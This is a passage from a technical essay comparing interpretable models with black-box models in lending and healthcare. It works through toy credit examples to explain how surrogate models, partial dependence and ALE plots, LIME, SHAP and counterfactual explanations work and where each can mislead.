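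Caruana also points out that the pattern is useful for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive under ordinary care should include it. Whether the model is right depends on the decision it informs, and someone has to be able to read the model to judge whether it suits that decision.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent results for black boxes in lending come from comparisons with logistic regression. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) found a similar gap on a standard dataset of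 Taiwanese credit card customers. The AUCs were about 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program.

In the largest of these studies, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 loans each. TabPFN-3 performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764. It is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables. A bank gives it past loans and new applications, and it makes predictions without further training. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, was the best conventional method, at 0.750.

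The gap between logistic regression and the black boxes depended on the amount of data. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the datasets down to 750 loans each, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. In an experiment on six large datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, the AUCs were 0.716, 0.770 and 0.783. A small lender would thus have gained almost nothing by replacing logistic regression with boosted trees, while a large one would have gained a lot. TabPFN-3 also had a fault that AUC does not measure: it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank can correct this bias afterwards if it knows about it.

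Logistic regression was probably not the best interpretable model available for these studies. It assumes that each extra euro of income has the same effect on the score for rich and poor applicants, unless an analyst prepares the data to allow for differences. A GAM can fit an effect that varies with income without that preparation, but Alcarva reports no result for one, and Baesens and colleagues did not include one among the 33 methods in their study.

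Some evidence suggests that a GAM would narrow the gap. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. Logistic regression scored 0.752, boosted trees 0.784 and the GAM with pairs 0.783. In credit, Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model she built with colleagues won a prize.

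| Comparison | Data | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | 14,199 pneumonia patients | GAM with pairs, 0.858 | Boosted trees, 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues | 296,724 hospital patients | GAM with pairs, 0.783 | Boosted trees, 0.784 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | 30,000 Taiwanese card customers | Logistic regression, 0.719 | XGBoost, 0.775 |
| Alcarva | 20,000 loan applications | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 |
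| Baesens and colleagues | Six large credit datasets | Logistic regression, 0.716 | TabPFN-3, 0.783 |

The large gaps in the table all involve logistic regression and credit, while the GAM results come from hospitals and from a team that helped develop the method. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and this may also be true of those who favour interpretable models. A lender that wants to know how well a GAM would perform on its own applicants has to test one.

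Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both methods on a total of 430 datasets and found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets with more inputs, though their advantage shrank over time. The review covers papers found up to November 2024, so it largely predates the newest foundation models.

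Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a new GAM with pairs that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. They also tested it on unfamiliar cases by leaving a region of the data out of training and then measuring accuracy on that region. Across 40 datasets, its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. A bank faces a similar problem when it starts lending to a new kind of customer, but the gaps in this test were artificial, and the models predicted quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

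GAMs do much worse in *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of methods for tabular data. The best version of the explainable boosting machine, a widely used GAM with pairwise terms, had a rating of 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, a 240-point gap means that the higher-rated method should win about four comparisons in five. Black boxes have improved since then. On a later leaderboard of 99 methods and 51 datasets in *TabAbax* (2026), a model called Kumo-Tabular beat its rivals in about 95% of comparisons.

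Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins. A model that always lost by 0.001 would have a very low rating, yet few lenders or patients would notice the difference. For example, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), a study of 442,067 people, reports scores of 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL.

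### What a gap in AUC means for a lender

Suppose that a lender has 20,000 applicants and that 15.2% of them, or 3,040 people, would default if they got a loan. It approves the half with the lowest estimated risk, so it makes 10,000 loans whichever model it uses. Assume that the risk scores of people who would repay follow a bell curve, and that the scores of people who would default follow another of the same width, centred $d$ standard deviations higher. Assume also that each model is as accurate on these applicants as it was in testing. The AUC then determines $d$:

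$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The cut-off $t$ that approves half the applicants satisfies

$$0.848\,\Phi(t) + 0.152\,\Phi(t - d) = 0.5$$

and the number of defaults among the 10,000 loans is $3{,}040\,\Phi(t - d)$. The table uses Alcarva's two AUC figures and adds an imaginary GAM that is 0.010 behind the neural network.

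| Model | AUC | Defaults per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at random | 0.500 | 1,520 |
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 680 |
| Imaginary GAM | 0.782 | 518 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 485 |

Switching from logistic regression to the neural network avoids about 195 defaults. Since the number of loans is fixed, about 195 more people who would repay get loans, so applicants benefit as well as the lender. If a default costs the lender €2,000 on average, the lender saves about €390,000. These benefits are a good reason to want a better model than logistic regression.

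The neural network's advantage over the imaginary GAM is a much weaker reason to want a black box. The network avoids only 33 more defaults, worth about €66,000, and an AUC gap of 0.001 would be worth about three defaults. The lender has to weigh that against the cost of validating the network and explaining 10,000 refusals when nobody can read the reasons directly from the model. The comparison would change with the size of the loans or the approval rate. Two models with the same AUC can also differ near the cut-off, so a lender should count the defaults on its own past loans instead of relying on bell curves.

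A lender could also combine the two approaches. Kanziga and colleagues added a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression scorecard, and the combined model matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. The scorecard determines nearly all of the result for some people, but for others the correction matters so much that the scorecard no longer explains the result. In East African survey data on who has a bank account, the share of people in this second group was 32 percentage points higher among those with only primary education or less than among better-educated people. With such a hybrid, the people least able to challenge a decision may therefore be more likely to receive one that the scorecard doesn't explain.

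### Where the argument is weakest

Images, sound and free text are the clearest exceptions. A scorecard can give points for a missed payment, but not for a single pixel or moment of sound, which means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have major advantages on such data, and Baesens and colleagues describe them as the uncontested state of the art for images and language. A hospital that wants software to find tumours in scans can't use a short list of rules instead.

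Rudin nevertheless thinks that image models can be partly interpretable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so they are not a later reconstruction, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. But it is harder to train, and people can see which parts it matched but not why it treated them as similar. A radiologist might find such a model useful, though she could not check it by hand as she could a scorecard.

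Good interpretable models can also be expensive to build. To find a short rule list, an algorithm has to minimise

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The formula is simple, but the number of possible lists is enormous. Rudin writes that checking all of them for even a fairly small dataset might take a laptop until the end of the universe. The algorithm behind her three-rule list uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most candidates, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

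Experts still have to choose meaningful inputs and decide what would make an interpretable model readable in their field. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical scorecard by hand before an algorithm helped him. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this work costs less than a flawed model, but she admits that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. The difference in effort is greater with foundation models, since a bank can get predictions from one without tuning it. The bank would still have to validate those predictions, and an interpretable model should be easier to validate, which would offset some of the effort of building it.

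Additive models, like trees and rule lists, can grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456 terms. They sorted the terms for each patient and found that usually fewer than 100 mattered. For one patient at very high risk, the top terms were the numbers of recent hospital stays. Each patient's list is exact because the score is the sum of its terms, but someone checking the whole model for another pattern like the asthma one would have to examine thousands of graphs.

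Even a few graphs can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in popular GAMs are often too irregular for an expert to compare with existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each heat map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs without pairs of variables and nearly as accurate as more complex models with pairs. A bank that chooses a GAM for its readability may have to give up a little accuracy to get graphs that its staff can check.

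## How surrogate models, partial dependence plots, LIME and SHAP work

A bank that decides a black-box model is accurate enough to use must still tell refused applicants why it refused them. Explanation tools differ in which cases they run through the model and how they summarise the results, and these choices can change the reason an applicant receives.

A model with two yes-or-no inputs can show this. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default from whether the applicant has high debt ($a = 1$) and whether she has a short credit history ($b = 1$). The bank refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.50. The four types of applicant are equally common.

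| Applicant | $(a, b)$ | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long history | (0, 0) | 0.10 | Approve |
| High debt, long history | (1, 0) | 0.20 | Approve |
| Low debt, short history | (0, 1) | 0.20 | Approve |
| High debt, short history | (1, 1) | 0.70 | Refuse |

The model fits in four lines and needs no tool to explain it, so a reader can check each tool's output against the model. High debt adds 0.10 to the estimate for a person with a long history and 0.50 for a person with a short one. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on another. The applicant who wants an explanation has both high debt and a short history.

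### Surrogate models

To build a surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on a set of cases and then trains a simple model to predict the black box's outputs instead of what really happened to the borrowers. The analyst reads the simple model in place of the black box. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, any interpretable approximation of this kind is an "explanation model". The surrogate is the model $g$, from some family of simple models, that minimises

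$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the cases, and $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement. The result is a simple rule that roughly imitates the black box across the chosen cases.

The simplest surrogate for the bank's model is the rule "approve everyone". It agrees with the model on 75% of applicants but disagrees on every refused one. The rule "refuse everyone with high debt" also agrees on 75%. It matches the model on every refused applicant but disagrees on people with high debt and long histories, whom the bank approves. A single fidelity figure can't distinguish these two rules, so an analyst would have to report agreement separately for approved and refused applicants. The first rule agrees with the model on 100% of approved applicants and 0% of refused ones, while the second agrees on 67% of approved applicants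 and 100% of refused ones.

Even perfect agreement on decisions is not enough. The additive formula that best fits the four estimates is

$$g(a, b) = 0.30a + 0.30b$$

The surrogate model gives 0.60 to the refused type and at most 0.30 to the others, so it reproduces every decision. But it puts the effect of high debt at 0.30 for everyone, which isn't the actual effect for anyone. Rudin made a similar objection to ProPublica's reconstruction of COMPAS.

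A decision tree with two questions would reproduce all four estimates exactly, because it would be the same model written differently. A tree short enough to read is unlikely to reproduce the estimates of a forest of five hundred trees exactly. The analyst has to choose how complicated the surrogate can be, which cases to train it on and how to measure its disagreement with the original model.

### Partial dependence plots and individual curves

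A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average output changes with one input. To plot debt, a program takes everyone in the data, sets their debt to low, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the results. It then sets everyone's debt to high and repeats the procedure. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write the general calculation, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, as

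$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S,\, x_{C_i})$$

where $x_S$ is the value under study and $x_{C_i}$ holds person $i$'s other inputs. In the example, the average is $(0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15$ with low debt and $(0.20 + 0.70)/2 = 0.45$ with high debt. An auditor would see a line rising by 0.30. That is the correct average, but it hides an effect of 0.10 for long histories and 0.50 for short ones.

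The auditor can draw a separate line for each person, which Goldstein and colleagues call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the example, half of these curves rise from 0.10 to 0.20 and the other half from 0.20 to 0.70. The PDP is their average. The curves would be parallel if debt had the same effect on everyone, so their different slopes reveal the interaction. An applicant's own curve is also a local explanation. The refused applicant's curve shows that her estimate would be 0.20 instead of 0.70 if she had low debt.

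Averaging can even hide strong effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input strongly raised the outcome for about half the cases and strongly lowered it for the rest. When they fitted boosted trees to the data, the PDP for that input was nearly flat, but the individual curves formed a clear X. In real housing data from Boston, the average predicted price of an area's homes hardly changed with the homes' age, but the individual curves mostly rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

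With thousands of applicants, the curves overlap too much to read. Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves from the same point, so that they differ only in how the predictions change, and colouring them by a second input. The analyst still has to guess which second input matters, and although the bank's model has only one candidate, a model with 50 inputs has 49.

### When inputs move together

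PDPs and individual curves both change one input while holding the others fixed, which causes problems if the inputs are correlated. To plot the effect of credit history from zero to forty years, for example, the program assigns forty years of history to twenty-year-olds. The training data contains no such people, so the model's estimates for them may depend on accidents of how it was fitted, but the PDP still includes those estimates in its averages.

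When the four types are not equally common, the rare ones can strongly affect the PDP. Suppose that 49% of applicants have low debt and a long history, 49% have high debt and a short history, and each mixed type makes up 1%. The PDP still rises from 0.15 to 0.45, because the program combines each level of debt with everyone's history, so half of each average comes from a mixed type that makes up only 1% of applicants. Suppose also that the model, trained on so few people with low debt and a short history, gives them 0.60 instead of 0.20. The rise in the plot shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10, even though the model's estimates for the other 99% of applicants are unchanged.

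One remedy, averaging only over real people, greatly overstates the effect of debt. With the original estimates, the average is about 0.10 for people with low debt and 0.69 for people with high debt. People with high debt nearly always have short histories too, so the difference of 0.59 combines the effects of both.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid both problems by making small changes to real cases. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, divides the range of an input into intervals that each contain about the same number of people. For a person in a given interval, the program runs the model at the interval's upper and lower ends, leaves everything else about the person unchanged and takes the difference. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

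$$\hat{f}_{\text{ALE}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{C_i}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{C_i})\big] - \text{constant}$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people in it, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant makes the plot average zero. For someone with three years of credit history, the method might compare the model's estimates at two years and at four. It never sets her history to forty years, and subtracting one estimate from the other cancels whatever her other inputs contribute on their own.

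Apley tested ALE plots on 200 simulated cases with two inputs that were almost equal, where the true outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$. A tree model fitted these cases well but had no data on cases with one low and one high input. The PDPs were badly wrong at low values because they relied on the tree's predictions for such cases, while the ALE plots stayed close to the true straight line and curve. Neural networks fitted to 50 new datasets gave similar results. ALE plots also require fewer runs of the model, and with 50 intervals a PDP needs 25 times as many.

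ALE plots can also hide interactions, because they too average over people. If debt can only be high or low, the only interval contains everyone, and the ALE plot rises by the same 0.30 as the PDP. Apley accepts that when inputs are correlated and interact strongly, it is unclear whether the effect of a single input means anything. He recommends also plotting pairs of inputs, which would reveal everything about the bank's model.

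### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It builds a surrogate for the model's behaviour around one case instead of everywhere. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching randomly chosen features off, which in the example means changing high debt to low or a short history to a long one. It runs the black box on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then selects a few features and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula $g$ minimises

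$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original case $x$, and $\Omega$ limits the number of features in the formula. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients show roughly how much each feature of this case raises or lowers the estimate in its neighbourhood.

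For the refused applicant there are only four possible copies, including the unchanged one. Suppose that each changed input multiplies a copy's weight by $w$. The coefficient for high debt is then a weighted average of its two true effects:

$$\frac{0.50 + 0.10w}{1 + w}$$

If all four types count equally ($w = 1$), the coefficient is 0.30, the same as in the additive surrogate. If each changed input cuts the weight to a quarter, the coefficient is 0.42. As $w$ approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 0.50, the true effect of high debt on someone with her short history. Each figure is correct for its own definition of the neighbourhood, and the applicant's file does not determine which definition to use.

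The formula can also give impossible values for more distant cases. When each change cuts the weight to a quarter, it gives about 0.68 for the applicant, close to the true 0.70, but a negative probability, −0.16, for someone with low debt and a long history. One remedy is to fit the line to log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment), which can take any value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the coefficients then no longer describe changes in the probability itself. The scale also affects how large the interaction looks. On the log-odds scale, the effect of high debt is 2.23 for short histories and 0.81 for long ones, a ratio of less than three to one, compared with five to one on the probability scale.

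Most models have too many inputs for LIME to try every combination. Twenty features give over a million combinations, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one of their timing examples. Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. Suppose LIME draws 20 copies of the refused applicant and weights them equally. In one run, twelve copies have a short history and eight a long one, with high and low debt equally common in each group. The coefficients are 0.34 for debt and 0.30 for history. In another run, eight copies have a short history and twelve a long one, and the coefficients are 0.26 for debt and 0.30 for history. The main reason in the explanation has changed from debt to history, although the model and the applicant are the same.

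Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME explanations, argues that users should not overlook it. More samples reduce the noise, and computer tests have measured how much remains in practice. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes LIME give the same answer every time, but a different set of random numbers could give a different answer.

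A straight line may also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may have no faithful explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, raises a related problem for lenders. A refused applicant may be far from anyone the bank would approve, and a line that fits well near her may be useless over that distance.

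LIME can still help find a model's faults, because a rough clue is enough for that. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one result listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

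### SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from the model's average estimate and divides the gap between that average and the applicant's own estimate among her inputs. The method of division comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how players who cooperate should share what they gain. The program reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected estimate, and averages the results over every possible order. For input $i$ out of $d$ inputs,

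$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected estimate when the program knows only those. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

When the four types of applicant are equally common, the average estimate is 0.30. Revealing only that the applicant has high debt raises it to 0.45, and so does revealing only that her history is short. Revealing both raises it to 0.70.

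| Order | Credited to high debt | Credited to short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 |
| History first | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| SHAP value (average) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.40, the gap between 0.30 and 0.70. LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's method is the only additive one with three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, missing inputs have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. This result determines how to divide the gap once someone has defined $v$, but leaves open whom to compare the applicant with and how to treat the inputs that the program has not yet revealed.

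A bank that used these values might tell the applicant that her debt and her short history contributed equally. That is true, but it omits that changing either one alone would have lowered her estimate to 0.20, far below the cut-off, and brought her approval. If she subtracted the 0.20 attributed to debt from her estimate, she would get 0.50 and conclude that paying off her debt would only just be enough.

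Analysts often average the sizes of SHAP values over many people to rank the inputs. In the example, the average is 0.15 for both debt and history, so they rank as equally important, but the ranking again does not show their interaction. In its checklist, the ICO asks organisations to explain interaction effects too. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, advise against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk, and recommend a PDP instead.

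### The choice of reference group

The equal split depends on comparing the applicant with a reference group, in this case everyone who applied. Using a different reference group can change the reason she receives.

| Reference group | Its average estimate | Credited to high debt | Credited to short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All approved applicants | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
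| Low debt, long history | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Low debt, short history | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| High debt, long history | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The applicant differs from people with low debt and a short history only in her debt, so debt accounts for the whole gap of 0.50. She differs from people with high debt and a long history only in her history. Every row is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example with the formula $x_1 x_2$ and conclude that each result is valid for its own comparison.

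The bank therefore has to decide which comparison a refused applicant should get. Lenders commonly use a single reference point with the best or nearly the best value of every input, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider the median or another percentile more reasonable. Using the best values for everyone treats applicants alike, but it may show an applicant how she falls short of an ideal customer when she only needs to reach the cut-off. The nearest point at which the bank would approve her is more useful to her, but it is harder for the bank to explain because it differs between applicants, and its position is uncertain because the bank estimates the approval boundary from data.

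Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of reference group affects the leading reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant, instead of 50 at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk, changed it for only about 7%.

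One applicant had recently been more than 90 days late on a payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Her estimate was about 1.76 log-odds units worse than the average for either reference group.

| Compared with | Late payments | Use of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random applicants who just passed | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Similar applicants who just passed | 0.61 | 1.14 |

The late payments could account for more than the whole gap because other parts of her record counted in her favour. The random group was also using 53% of its credit on average, so her use of credit did not stand out. Everyone in the similar group had also been late with a payment, but they were using only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because her explanation changed unusually sharply, so she is an extreme case. The official commentary on US credit rules describes comparing an applicant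 either with those around the passing score or with all applicants, so a lender has some choice.

That freedom is a good reason to fix the reference group before anyone sees the explanations. Otherwise a bank could try several groups and report the least awkward reason. The choice of group is also a problem in medicine, where Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient in a dataset, whom SHAP often uses for comparison, may not resemble a typical clinical case.

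### Interventional and conditional SHAP

The bank also has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown inputs from the reference group without considering the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in from people who share the applicant's known inputs. The two versions define the expected estimate as

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

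where $x_S$ contains the known inputs and $X_{\bar{S}}$ the unknown ones. The versions agree if the inputs are independent, as they are when the four types are equally common. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that global importance measures built on these two kinds of averaging often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated.

Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that ignores credit history and estimates the risk at 0.10 for low debt and 0.70 for high debt. Half of the applicants have high debt. Among those with high debt, 90% have a short history, and among those with low debt, 90% have a long one. The average estimate is 0.40, so for an applicant with high debt and a short history, SHAP divides the 0.30 gap between 0.40 and 0.70 among the features. Interventional SHAP credits all of it to debt. Conditional SHAP credits 0.18 to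 debt and 0.12 to history, because applicants with a short history are more likely to have high debt. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that the conditional version can mislead.

An applicant who believed the conditional explanation might wait years for a longer history, even though it could not change her estimate. For this reason, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, prefer interventional SHAP for explaining loan refusals. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both interventional and conditional SHAP values. They then changed up to ten inputs to their average values in order of rank, and the estimated risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is not very surprising, since in a linear model the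 interventional value is exactly the effect of setting an input to its average. The result confirms that the method works as defined, but many applicants could not make such changes in practice.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to an input that a model does not use, if that input is correlated with ones the model does use. For example, Chen and colleagues built a model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave the index some credit. An auditor could use this property to look for signs that a lending model was using other inputs as substitutes for a protected characteristic such as race. Chen and colleagues also found the conditional version better for identifying which genes affected a simulated response to a drug, where the researcher wants to learn about the world rather than about a particular model.

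Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one in general. They note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional formula but assumed that the inputs were independent to make the calculation practical, which in effect gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues think that this approximation was conceptually better than the definition, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by making it truly conditional were a mistake.

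The interventional version, however, has the same weakness as a PDP. It mixes the applicant's inputs with other people's, so it can run the model on what Chen and colleagues call "impossible data points". The conditional version avoids this but requires a further model of how the inputs are related, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. For a loan refusal, the interventional version is the better choice because it never gives credit to an input that the model does not use. A lender that uses it should still check how many of the mixed cases resemble real applicants.

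### Exact and sampled values

Calculating exact SHAP values requires the expected estimate for every set of inputs. Two inputs have four such sets, but 20 inputs have 1,048,576, and each set requires running the model on the whole reference group. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs. A program can instead approximate the values by sampling some of the possible orders of the inputs and averaging the results. In the example, a program that sampled only one order would give debt a value of either 0.15 or 0.25 instead of 0.20. Halving the typical error takes four times as many sampled orders.

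Lundberg and Lee proposed a more efficient approximation called Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear formula, as LIME does. A combination that keeps $|z|$ of the applicant's $d$ inputs gets the weight

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives a combination with only one of the applicant's ten inputs the same weight as one with nine, and 70 times the weight of one with five. LIME, by contrast, steadily reduces the weight of copies as they become less like the applicant. SHAP values therefore do not describe the model's behaviour close to the applicant, even though they explain only her estimate.

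For forests and boosted trees, the TreeSHAP program can compute exact values by following the branches of each tree. Its work grows with the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth, but not exponentially with the number of inputs. A bank with a forest of five hundred trees would therefore not need to sample orders of the inputs. The program has two settings, one that uses a reference dataset and one that follows the proportions of training cases in each branch, and their results differ if the inputs are correlated. The values are exact only in the sense that they have no sampling error for the chosen setting.

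### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Ideally it is the smallest such change, which means finding the case $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.50$$

where $D$ measures the size of the change. In the example there are two equally small changes, from high debt to low and from a short history to a long one. Either brings the estimate down to 0.20. This is the fact that the SHAP values against all applicants left out. The applicant cannot lengthen her credit history except by waiting, so a useful program would let the bank mark which inputs she can change.

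The bank also has to choose how many alternatives to offer and how to measure distance, such as whether $1,000 of debt is a bigger change than a year of history. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, in practice, programs search by rules of thumb and may miss the smallest change. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee the outcome it describes, because the bank may have retrained the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

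SHAP and the counterfactual agree when the reference for SHAP is one of the nearest approved cases. If that reference is someone with low debt and a short history, SHAP attributes the applicant's entire gap of 0.50 to debt, which is also the feature that the counterfactual changes. The following table shows what each tool can be used for and how readers tend to misunderstand it.

| Tool | Question answered | Choices the user must make | Typical misreading |
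|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | What simple rule roughly imitates the model? | Type and size of the simple model, training cases, measure of agreement | High overall agreement means that it is right about refused applicants |
| PDP | How does the average estimate change with one input? | Input, range of values, people to average over | The average effect applies to everyone |
| Individual curves | How does each person's estimate change with one input? | Input, which curves to show, how to colour them | Every point on a curve describes a realistic person |
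| ALE plot | How does the estimate change, on average, when real cases change slightly? | Input, number of intervals | Avoiding unrealistic cases also reveals interactions |
| LIME | What linear formula fits the model near this case? | Meaning of "near", number of samples, number of features, scale | The coefficients are fixed facts about the case |
| SHAP | How does the gap from a reference average divide among the inputs? | Reference group, interventional or conditional version, exact or sampled values | A value shows what would happen if the applicant changed that input |
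| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have reversed the decision? | Measure of distance, which inputs may change, number of alternatives | The change named is the only way to get approval, or guarantees it later |

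## Mathematical results on what these explanations can show

An applicant who learns that her income counted against her will probably draw further conclusions, such as that a raise would help or that the bank would have approved a richer neighbour. Several groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when such conclusions are sound. Most of their results assume that the tool has calculated its explanation exactly, so sampling noise does not cause the failures they describe.

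### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues compare what a person knows before and after she receives an explanation. She begins with some background knowledge about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. The bank then tells her the output $f(x_0)$ for her own case $x_0$, which leaves the models

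$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

Finally she receives an explanation $\mathcal{E}$, which leaves those that would also have produced the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

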